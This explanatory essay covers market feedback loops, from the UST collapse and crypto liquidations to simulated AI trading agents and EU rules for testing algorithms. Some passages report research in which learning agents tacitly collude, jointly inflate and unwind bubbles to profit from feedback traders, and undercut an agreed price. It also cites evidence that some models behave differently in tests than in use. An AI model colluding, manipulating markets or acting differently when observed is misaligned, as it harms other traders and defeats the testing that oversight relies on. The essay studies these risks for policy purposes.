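Terra survived UST's first break from $1. In May 2021, LUNA fell from $16 to $4 after China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrencies, and UST dropped 10 percent below $1. Terraform itself carried out nearly all the exchanges of UST for LUNA and presumably kept the LUNA instead of selling it, so each redeemed dollar did little damage to LUNA's price. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleges that a trading firm, identified as Jump Trading, also bought over 62 million UST in return for discounted tokens.

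Only 2 to 2.5 billion UST existed at the time, so a few buyers could move the price. Other investors didn't know about the support and seem to have taken the recovery as proof that the rule worked. A year later, they could see that Terraform was defending 18.5 billion UST with about $2.5 billion.

Outside collateral gives more reliable protection. Liu and colleagues note that Dai often strayed from $1 until its reserves included stablecoins backed by traditional assets. On 19 November 2026, holders of USDS, a stablecoin issued by the system that grew out of Dai's, Sky, exchanged more than $2 billion of it, about 40 percent of the total, for the dollar-backed stablecoin USDC. USDS stayed at $1, according to Basis Desk's *Sky Absorbs $2B Redemption Wave as USDS Peg Holds* (2026). These redemptions used up reserves without lowering the price of the assets that remained, whereas redemptions of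 UST lowered the price of LUNA.

A borrower can also stop the loop by repaying before liquidation starts. In late November 2026, WLFI, a token from the Trump family-backed company World Liberty Financial, lost more than half its value in a day. Crypto With Block's *WLFI Crashes 50%, USD1 Dips Below $1* (2026) reports that the company's stablecoin, USD1, dipped to 94 cents before recovering to almost $1. World Liberty sold ether from its reserves and paid down loans to avoid a liquidation spiral, according to Basis Desk's *World Liberty WLFI Hits Record Low Amid USD1 Depeg* (2026). This protects the borrower, but selling ether shifts some of the pressure to everyone else who has borrowed against it.

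A much broader fall followed within days. Government agencies and technology companies had urged businesses to upgrade their encryption, and investors feared that advances in AI had put the security of cryptocurrencies at risk. On the evening of 4 December, bitcoin fell about 10 percent in 30 minutes (Berkowitz, 2026, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*). By the next morning, more than 500,000 traders had faced liquidation.

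Exchanges liquidated $3.74 billion of positions in the 24 hours to early 5 December, the fifth-largest total on record, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026). Bitcoin lost 14 percent in a day, but liquidations were only about a fifth of the October 2025 figure, partly because the whole crypto market had shrunk by more than half since its peak in late 2025. Relative to the size of the market, liquidations were still less than half as large as in October 2025.

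Traders had probably borrowed less, or had already lost their leveraged positions as prices fell over the previous year. But Garcia Seuma studied seven crashes between 2022 and 2025 and found that neither the amount of borrowing, nor price impact, nor the product of the two predicted how severe a crash would become. The number of liquidation prices just below the current price might be a better predictor, but Garcia Seuma did not test it.

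## Do more capable trading agents dampen or amplify swings?

Leveraged funds, portfolio insurers and liquidation programs trade by rules that ignore whether the price is reasonable, and a more capable trader can often predict their trades. It might buy what they are forced to sell, which would soften a fall in prices, or sell before they do, which would deepen it. Economists were debating which is more likely long before any trader used AI.

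### Two theories of speculation

In a 1953 essay on exchange rates, Milton Friedman argued that speculators can destabilise prices in general only if they lose money. A speculator profits by buying when the price is low, which raises it, and selling when the price is high, which lowers it. Profitable speculation therefore makes swings smaller, and speculators who make them larger eventually go broke. On this view, more capable traders should dampen price swings.

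In 1990 J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann published a counterexample that depends on positive-feedback traders, who buy after prices rise. Suppose a share trades at $100, and good news is about to raise its value to $110. Feedback traders want to hold 500,000 shares for every dollar the price rose in the previous round. The other investors together will sell a million shares for every dollar the price exceeds what they think the share is worth. They won't sell more because the share's final value also includes an unforeseeable surprise, which makes betting on a fall risky.

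If nobody learns the news early, the price stays at $100 in the first round and goes to $110 in the second, when the news comes out. If some speculators learn it in the first round and bid the price up to $110, feedback traders will respond to the $10 rise by buying 5 million shares in the second round, and the price has to reach $115 before others will sell that many. Speculators who foresee this will pay up to $115 in the first round. But a $15 rise would attract even more feedback buying and push the second-round price to $117.50, so speculators will pay that instead, and so on up to $120.

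The loop gain is 0.5, so the loop multiplies the $10 of news by 1/(1 − 0.5), the same formula as for forced selling, and the price rises by $20. This loop runs through the speculators' forecasts, so the price reaches $120 before the feedback traders have bought anything. The speculators then profit by selling the feedback traders shares worth $110 for $120. The speculators sell when the price is high, as Friedman said they would, but it is high because they bought earlier. De Long and colleagues pointed to the investor George Soros, who had described making money from the 1960s boom in conglomerates by joining the crowd and selling later.

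Whether rational speculation destabilises or steadies prices depends on timing. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) generalises the model to more trading rounds and covers both cases. In its example, adding a third round before the final surprise reverses the original result, so speculation steadies prices.

| Round | Two rounds, no speculators | Two rounds, speculators | Three rounds, no speculators | Three rounds, speculators |
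|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $120 | $100 | $110 |
| 2 | $110 | $120 | $110 | $110 |
| 3 | – | – | $115 | $110 |

With three rounds and no speculators, feedback traders buy in response to the jump in round 2 and push the price to $115. Speculators prevent this. If the price were above $110 in round 2, they would know it was about to fall, because feedback traders sell once a price stops rising. Betting on that fall would carry no risk, so speculators would keep selling until the price returned to $110. Speculation therefore amplifies the news only when betting against an inflated price is risky or expensive, as it usually is in real markets.

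More capable agents could raise or lower the loop gain. If they doubled the number of shares investors would sell for each dollar of overpricing, the gain in the two-round market would fall to 0.25 and the peak price to about $113. If they instead chased rising prices, increasing feedback buying by half, the gain would rise to 0.75 and the peak price to $140.

De Long and colleagues assumed that speculators already understand the market. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives the same amplification for agents that have to learn. They trade with an automated market maker, a program common in crypto that sets its price by a formula. The agents can learn different outcomes depending on how they start. The paper also calculates a threshold at which human or software market makers stop providing liquidity, and finds that liquidity may not return when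 conditions recover to their level just before the collapse. For example, market makers might leave when volatility passes 3 percent but come back only when it drops below 2 percent. The paper proves these results as theorems and checks them by simulation.

### Agents that react

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which Q-learning algorithms act as speculators. The algorithms receive information about an asset's value and set how much to trade on it. The other participants are a market maker, long-term investors who pay little attention to information, and noise traders, whose orders are random.

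The speculators face much the same problem as Cournot firms deciding how much to produce. Suppose two of them know that a $100 share is worth $110, and every million shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 3.33 million shares, the price rises to $106.67, and they make about $22 million between them. If they act as a cartel, they buy 5 million shares in total, the price stops at $105, and they make $25 million. The cartel earns more by moving the price only half of the way to $110, instead of two thirds.

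The algorithms learned to hold back in this way without communicating. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* explains that their reasons depended on how much noise there was. With little noise, an unusually large price movement revealed that somebody had traded too aggressively. The others then punished everyone by trading aggressively too, so the algorithms learned not to provoke them. With a lot of noise, prices revealed too little for this to work, but aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck and the algorithms gave up on them too soon. Dou and his co-authors call this "artificial stupidity". With a moderate amount of noise, neither mechanism worked well and the algorithms competed.

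Either kind of collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. Prices that respond weakly to news may look calm, but a forced sale moves the price further when liquidity is low. Such agents could therefore dampen small swings and still make a crash worse.

### Agents that plan

These algorithms only react to past outcomes. A second paper by the same three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), adds a planning module that lets an algorithm anticipate how its trades will change the conditions it faces later. The simulated market now also includes positive-feedback investors, as well as arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing, but only within limits. A few large speculators have better information than everyone else.

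The planning speculators learned to push prices further than the news justified. When the asset's value rose, they bought together and drove the price above that value, and feedback investors followed. The speculators then sold until the price returned to the asset's value, an unwinding that Goldstein (2026) describes as a "crash-like reversal". They could do the reverse after bad news. Neither the reactive algorithms nor speculators who simply competed produced this pattern.

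Planning a bubble together is harder than holding back together. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator has a reason to abandon the plan and sell before the others. Punishment is also weak if a speculator deserts early, because there may not yet be a large bubble to exclude it from. The algorithms solved both problems with compounded price-trigger rules, a more elaborate version of the threats that the reactive algorithms had learned. They did so without communicating or being instructed to manipulate the market.

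This is the most direct evidence that greater capability can amplify swings, since speculators given the ability to plan used the same kind of information differently. But it comes from simulations, and the speculators settled on destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. Real markets contain predictable followers, such as leveraged funds that must buy after every rise. Whether there are enough of them to make bubbles profitable probably varies by asset, and such bubbles would be more likely in a small stock with a large leveraged fund than in a broad share index.

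Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because algorithms have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. That is reasonable for Q-learning, whose only inputs are the current state and its profits, but less convincing for language models. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in use. Even a Q-learning agent can learn something different in a real market if the other traders differ from the simulated ones.

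Language-model traders may not yet plan well enough to coordinate a bubble. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tests them in prediction markets, where the price represents the probability of an event, and instructs them to maximise their payoff over the current and all future rounds. The agents revealed little of their information at first, then became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9. They followed this pattern even when every market lasted nine rounds. Becoming more truthful in round 3 could be a strategy if the market ended then, but it had no obvious purpose in a nine-round market, and the paper concludes that the agents could not plan ahead.

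That conclusion applies to the models in the experiment, and newer ones may do better. The vending agent that undercut its agreed price by a cent was already planning at least one step ahead.

Language models can create a bubble without planning one. The agents in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) forecast that recent price movements would continue, and their simulated markets produced the same kinds of bubbles seen in experiments with people. Changing the agents' prompts changed the bubbles' size. An owner's instructions could therefore matter as much as the model's ability, because an agent told to watch momentum becomes a feedback trader.

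### A run on a simulated fund

Swings can also start when investors withdraw their money and force a fund to sell. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares how Q-learning algorithms and language models behave as mutual fund investors.

Each investor decides whether to redeem its shares early or stay until the fund's investment matures. When many redeem, the fund has to sell illiquid assets, and the investors who stay bear the cost. This gives an investor more reason to redeem if it expects others to. Regardless of what the others do, an investor should redeem if the investment is weak enough and stay if it is strong enough. In between, everyone redeeming and everyone staying can both be equilibria, because each investor does best by doing what all the others do.

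| Situation | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak investment | All redeem | All redeem |
| Strong investment | All stay | All stay |
| In between | All switch at the same sharp threshold | Some redeem and some stay |
| Investment may default | Redeem too often, even when staying pays more | Much the same as without default |
| Each investor gets a slightly different signal about the investment | Some keep redeeming unnecessarily | Nearly all switch close to the threshold that theory predicts |

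Default risk should have made no difference, because the investors were supposed to care only about the average return, which was the same with and without it. The language models worked out the average, while the Q-learning algorithms had to learn by incurring losses. This led to what psychologists call the hot stove effect, in which someone burned once avoids the stove even when it is cold.

The Q-learning formula shows how this can happen. Suppose redeeming always pays $10, while staying pays $12 with 90% probability and nothing if there is a default, for an average of $10.80. With a learning rate of 0.15, one default lowers a correct estimate for staying from $10.80 to $9.18, below the $10 from redeeming. Three good outcomes in a row would bring the estimate back above $10, but an algorithm that has almost stopped experimenting will rarely stay invested, so it may never correct its estimate.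 Its redemptions also lower the payoff for those who stay, which can lead other algorithms to redeem. The speculators in the noisy market made a similar mistake.

The language models disagreed because they made different predictions about what the others would do. Models with identical prompts gave different reasons, each of which made sense on its own. Anand and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were reasoning about the game, since models that had memorised the textbook answer should have agreed. The researchers inferred the predictions from the models' written reasoning, which is imperfect evidence, as it was for the pricing agents.

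In this experiment, the investors that could reason made fewer needless withdrawals, so capability reduced the risk of forced selling. But nobody could predict how many would withdraw when the investment was of middling quality. A fund manager who expects a quarter of investors to withdraw and keeps enough cash for that still has to sell assets if half do.

The same agents may also differ in how they respond to measures meant to prevent a run. The researchers told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that Q-learning algorithms and language models would probably react differently to swing pricing, in which investors who leave when many others do receive a slightly lower price to cover the fund's cost of selling assets.

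### Do similar agents make the same mistakes?

A market can reach a sensible price even when most traders are poorly informed, provided their errors cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that errors may not cancel out if agents share a model or have learned from similar data, because the agents may then make the same ones.

Suppose 100 agents estimate the value of a share, and each is typically wrong by $10. If their errors are independent, the average of the estimates is typically wrong by only $1. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.3, the average is typically wrong by about $5.50. Adding another 900 agents barely helps, because averaging can't remove the part of the error that the agents share.

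*Ex Machina* complicates this concern, because copies of one model with the same prompt still disagreed when the outcome depended on guessing what others would do. Sharing a model therefore doesn't always make agents herd. Agents with different models can easily herd if they are all instructed to sell after a 10 percent loss, so an agent's loss limits may be a better predictor of forced selling than its model.

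Diverse agents with good information could make markets more stable. *Deep Learning to Trade* (Sangiorgi, 2025) cites evidence that machine learning improves price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what companies are worth. It also notes the concern that many traders with similar strategies could make markets fragile. A trader who knows what a share is worth can buy when others are forced to sell. In the 2010 flash crash, when Accenture shares fell to one cent, an agent that could check the news and other markets within a second would have had good reason to buy them, and less reason to pause than many firms' systems did.

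But knowing an asset's value isn't always enough to dampen a swing. In 2010 arbitrageurs may have run into their position limits, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, reducing the reward for buying in a crash. Better information lowers the loop gain only if the agent also has enough money to act on it and is allowed to keep its position while prices are still falling.

Better information can also speed up a run. Danielsson (2024) uses game theory to analyse a financial system where AI processes information better and faster than people but relies on common data. Crises in this system become faster and more severe because everyone learns of the danger at once and gains from being first to leave. Today, slow investors give others time to sell or to find out that the danger was exaggerated.

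The economist Markus Brunnermeier, who helped develop the theory of margin spirals, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. Prices would then become harder to interpret. This could deepen a crash because few investors buy when they can't tell why others are selling, which is the reason Gennotte and Leland gave for the 1987 crash. Brunnermeier's argument is conceptual. Among other measures, he recommends keeping some markets separate so that people can still trade if the automated ones fail.

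### What central banks expect

The Bank of England has become more concerned about trading agents as they have become more capable. Jonathan Hall is an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. In a 2024 speech at the University of Exeter, he warned that "deep trading agents" might amplify shocks or collude in ways that are hard to detect, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep*. In October 2025, he told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, but he named herding as a possible one.

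Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026. It said it was already running simulations and working with authorities in other countries to study how agents might affect trading (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

Breeden gave the Bank's fullest account of the problem in *Agents of change* (June 2026). She said that agents that respond in the same way to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress, especially if their objectives drift from the ones they were given. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which observes language-model agents in a simulated market to find out which features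 of their design lead to herding. Breeden described this work as experimental and gave no results.

The speech also raised three possible remedies. Authorities could make sure markets are resilient enough for AI agents, build public policy aims into the agents' objectives, or create a kill switch that limits or stops trading across a whole market if faulty models cause a meltdown. The 2016 sterling crash shows why the switch would need to cover the whole market, since a pause in futures alone probably made it worse. Even a market-wide halt would be hard to arrange for assets that trade in many countries, such as currencies and cryptocurrencies.

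By November, Hall was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its assessment later that month, the Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Hall's three concerns closely match what the simulated speculators did, but neither the simulations nor the Bank's warnings estimate how likely such behaviour is in a real market.

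### Has it happened yet?

No public inquiry appears to have traced a crash or a bubble to trading agents that learn or plan for themselves. The programs behind the 2010 flash crash and the 2018 volatility collapse followed instructions that people had written. The OECD's incident monitor recorded Breeden's June warning about AI trading agents as something that could plausibly lead to harm (OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks*, 2026).

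One reason may be that few such agents have had much money to trade with. Breeden said in June that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

Outsiders would struggle to recognise more capable trading agents. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so he and his colleagues rely on simulations. Even the confidential records from 2010, which identified every account, didn't describe the software each one used. To outsiders, a coordinated bubble could look like ordinary enthusiasm followed by profit-taking.

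Price records could still provide some evidence. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* argues that regulators need statistics that measure how successive price changes are related, such as the variance ratio. If each minute's price change is independent of the last, the variance of five-minute changes is five times that of one-minute changes. The five-minute variance is larger than that if prices tend to keep moving in the same direction, as they would while agents were inflating a bubble. Human trend-followers produce the same pattern, so a regulator would also need to know which accounts started the movement and what software they were running.

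## Can testing an algorithm before use reveal how it will behave among others?

Price records can reveal a feedback loop only after it has started. To prevent problems earlier, MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, requires firms to test their trading algorithms before using them. Article 17 applies to trading firms. Article 48 requires exchanges and other trading venues to make their members test their algorithms and to provide environments for testing.

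The European Commission sets out the details in two further regulations, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) for firms and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) for venues.

### From design to live trading

Suppose a trading firm writes a program to limit its losses when share prices fall. For every 1 percent that prices drop in one minute, the program sells €60 million of shares in the next.

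The firm first has to set out how it will develop and test the program. Its methods must ensure that the program doesn't behave in unintended ways, keeps working in a stressed market and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading conditions. The EU uses that term for a market that no longer forms prices or functions in an orderly way. The firm must run these tests separately from its live systems, but it can build its own test environment or use one from an exchange or a software supplier.

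The firm must also run a conformance test of the program on the exchange's facilities, and only the firm receives the results. The test checks whether the program can place, change and cancel orders, read the exchange's data correctly, and recover from a lost connection or a trading halt.

The firm then certifies to the exchange that it has tested the program to avoid creating or contributing to disorderly trading conditions, and explains how it did the testing. The exchange must offer facilities for such tests, but the firm doesn't have to use them. The exchange also doesn't have to check whether the firm's method was adequate or what the test found.

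A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch. Before it, the firm limits how many securities the program trades and on how many venues, the size of its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. The firm should keep these limits cautious and monitor the program more closely than usual. This controlled deployment may be the first time the program interacts with other firms' live algorithms.

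Once a year, the firm must review its algorithms and run stress tests to show that its systems can handle twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months. These tests can show whether the firm's computers will cope with a busy market, but not whether its trading will make the market worse. The sell program in the 2010 flash crash kept up with rising volume, but it contributed to the crash by selling faster as volume rose.

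### When a firm has to test again

National regulators had applied these rules differently. On 26 February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, guidance for supervisors and firms meant to make national approaches more consistent. The briefing isn't binding, and nobody has to explain a decision not to follow it. But in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS advises treating it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

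ESMA defines an algorithm as computer instructions that determine at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. A trader who approves every order by hand is still trading algorithmically if software set the quantity. Using software only to identify investment opportunities doesn't count as algorithmic trading, provided no algorithm carries out the trade.

Firms must repeat their tests after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. Examples include new decision rules, different risk limits, a new data supplier, a move into another market, and retraining a machine-learning component. Small adjustments can add up to a material change, so Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* advises firms to assess their combined effect. This assessment matters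 most for agents that keep learning after the test.

Neither MiFID II nor the detailed rules for firms mention AI specifically. ESMA recommends that national regulators check how firms account for AI in their yearly reviews, and it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions.

ESMA's examples of material changes don't include a change in other firms' algorithms. If a competitor launches a program that also sells after prices fall, the Amsterdam firm's program will trade in a different market, but nothing on the list would prompt a new test. Firms also have pre-trade controls, which block unsuitable orders before they reach the market. ESMA does expect firms to retest these controls after a major change in market conditions that could make them ineffective. It also considers it good practice to measure the market impact of orders during the day and adjust the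 controls' limits accordingly.

### The Nordic flash crash of 2 May 2022

ESMA's attention to these controls stems from an accident at Citigroup. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at the bank's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains that the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead. The resulting order was worth $444 billion, which implies a price of about $7,650 per unit.

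The order system listed 711 warnings in a single window that showed only 18 at a time. The trader overrode all the warnings that the system allowed traders to override.

| What happened | Value of the order still active |
|---|---|
| The trader loads the basket, and warnings appear at 8:56 a.m. London time | $444 billion |
| The order system blocks part of it | $196 billion |
| The execution system blocks seven more orders | $189 billion |
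| The execution system suspends 242 orders during trading | about $26 billion |
| The trader cancels what is left at 9:10 a.m. | none, after sales of $1.4 billion |

A limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the order at the start. Citi's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, but the London desk had none. London did have a limit of $2 billion per stock, but the basket's 349 stocks averaged about $1.3 billion each, so many of the orders were small enough to pass.

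The execution algorithm worked as designed. It targeted the volume-weighted average price, so it divided each order into small pieces and sold them over the rest of the day. This gave the trader time to notice the mistake, but the algorithm could not detect that the order itself was wrong.

Share prices fell across Europe within minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain dropped by just over 4 percent. Stockholm's main index was down 8 percent at one point but later recovered most of the loss, according to Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday thinned trading* (2022). A public holiday had closed the London market, so fewer people were trading than usual.

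The crash began with one firm's error, as Knight Capital's losses did in 2012, and Citi's sales would have lowered prices even if nobody had reacted. Other firms' programs may then have deepened the fall. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* quotes John Plassard, a director at the Swiss bank Mirabaud, who blamed "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered" more than the mistake itself. Plassard offered an informed opinion but no estimate of how much the other programs sold. The British regulators wrote only that Citi's sales coincided with the drop.

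Citi lost $48 million on the trades. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, fined it £33.9 million. Germany's regulator fined another Citi subsidiary nearly €13 million, as Banking Dive reported.

In its *Final Notice* (2024), the PRA found that Citi had tested its systems one at a time, without following trades through several of them. It concluded that a test of the whole path could have exposed gaps in the controls. Citi could have run such a test because it controlled all of those systems, but a firm can't test its competitors' algorithms this way.

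In 2024 ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU. They found that most firms had them but set them up in different ways, and not always robustly. The 2026 briefing therefore gives detailed advice on these controls, such as applying limits to the original order as well as to the pieces an algorithm splits it into.

### Two programs that pass alone and fail together

The most common way to test a trading program is to replay recorded prices and see what it would have done. Those prices reflect the reactions of everyone who was trading at the time, but none of those traders can react to the new program.

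Suppose €100 million of sales lowers the market by 1 percent. For each 1 percent fall, the Amsterdam firm's program, A, sells €60 million, and a Paris firm's program, B, sells €50 million. The table shows how far prices fall each minute, in percentage points, after bad news lowers them by 1 percent.

| Minute | Recorded prices | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
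| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.38 | 1.97 | 7.72 |

In a replay, each program sells once and stops, because the recorded price doesn't respond to the sale. A more careful test would include the program's own price impact. The price then falls further, but the fall still dies away, because the loop gain is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Both firms could honestly certify that their programs had passed. When the programs trade in the same market, the loop gain is 1.1, and the fall speeds up until something outside the loop stops it.

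Limits that firms set before deployment could stop the feedback loop. If each of the two programs may sell at most €200 million, their sales can lower the market by at most four further points. But the combined limit grows with the number of firms. Ten programs with the same limit could lower prices by 20 points without any firm exceeding its own limit.

A drop in liquidity can also invalidate a test result. If half the buyers leave and €50 million of sales is enough to lower the market by 1 percent, A's loop gain doubles to 1.2, and A would fail even without B. A firm that measures its price impact during the day, as ESMA suggests, might notice this, but it still can't see how much B would sell.

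The venue rules require tests of "the reaction of the algorithm or strategy" to conditions that could create a disorderly market. A firm can meet this requirement by simulating a sudden 10 percent fall in price and checking that its program responds sensibly. This test would catch a program that goes wrong in a crash, but it can miss one that helps cause the crash, because the program's selling doesn't deepen the simulated fall.

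### Can a simulated market supply the missing reactions?

A simulator can replace the recording with artificial traders that respond to the program being tested. In 2019 the computer scientist Tucker Balch and colleagues compared the two approaches and noted that a replayed market barely adapts to the new program, while a market of artificial traders adapts but may not be realistic.

The artificial traders are the hardest part of a simulator to get right, because firms keep their algorithms secret and the designer has to guess how they react. Small errors in these guesses greatly change the predicted outcome when the loop gain is close to one. If the true gain is 0.96 and the simulator gives 0.8, the designer will expect a shock to grow fivefold when it would really grow 25-fold.

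Researchers often judge a simulator by whether its prices share statistical features with real prices, such as long quiet periods interrupted by bursts of large movements. This is weak evidence that the artificial traders react like real ones, because Galla and Farmer found the same pattern in players learning games with random payoffs and no market.

Comparing a prediction with what happens in a real market is a better check, and Bramante's experiment with two repricers is a small example. The predicted sawtooth appeared, but the repricer that anticipated its rival won the featured position less often than predicted. A simulator may therefore be better at detecting a loop than at measuring its strength. That would still help a firm decide whether to launch a program, but it wouldn't be enough to certify the program as safe when the estimated gain is near one.

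Exchanges' test facilities may reveal even less. EU rules let an exchange offer either a simulator that copies the live market as realistically as possible or "testing symbols", which are dummy securities that members can trade. An exchange doesn't have to measure or publish how closely its simulator matches the real market. With testing symbols, a program can interact with other firms' programs only if those firms happen to be testing at the same time, and they have little reason to trade a dummy security as they would a real one.

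A regulator could instead run many firms' programs in one shared simulator. The Bank of England's Project Logos does something similar with language-model agents, but to study how they behave rather than to check products that firms plan to use. Testing every combination would be impractical, since 20 programs can form more than a million groups.

For simple selling rules, a regulator might not need a simulator if each firm reported how much its programs would sell after price falls of 1, 5 and 10 percent. In the example, the two firms would report €60 million and €50 million for a 1 percent fall. The regulator could multiply the total, €110 million, by the market's price impact to get the loop gain of 1.1. Neither firm would have to reveal its code. National regulators could probably collect these figures, because Article 17 already allows them to ask firms about their strategies and tests.

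This sum would miss programs that react to something other than price, such as trading volume. It would also become outdated as agents learned or liquidity changed. But it would address the main gap in the current system, in which each firm tests its own reactions and nobody adds them up.

### Britain, the United States and online shops

Britain kept the EU's testing rules after Brexit. Its version of the European Commission's rules for firms is nearly identical, and *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, part of the UK rules for venues, requires the same certificate from members. The PRA's rulebook also requires firms to ensure their systems are "fully tested and properly monitored". Citi's fine was partly for breaking this rule, so the duty has some force even though exchanges don't have to check the certificates.

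American regulators rely more on limits than on tests. A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block erroneous orders and orders above set credit limits. The SEC enforced it against Knight Capital. In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring firms that trade futures by algorithm to test their programs, and exchanges to provide test environments. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead. Neither the SEC's rule nor the CFTC's principles require a certificate like the one EU firms give their exchanges.

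Retail pricing software faces no comparable duty under these laws. MiFID II covers financial instruments, so a shop can switch on a repricer without testing it. The EU's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk systems. As CMS notes, these include systems that price life and health insurance, but currently not trading systems. Ordinary shop pricing isn't on the high-risk list either, and a repricer that only follows its owner's if-then rules probably doesn't meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

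Online sellers could test algorithms together more easily than trading firms can. A repricing company could repeat Bramante's two-account experiment with its own most popular settings, and a low price ceiling would limit any upward price spiral.
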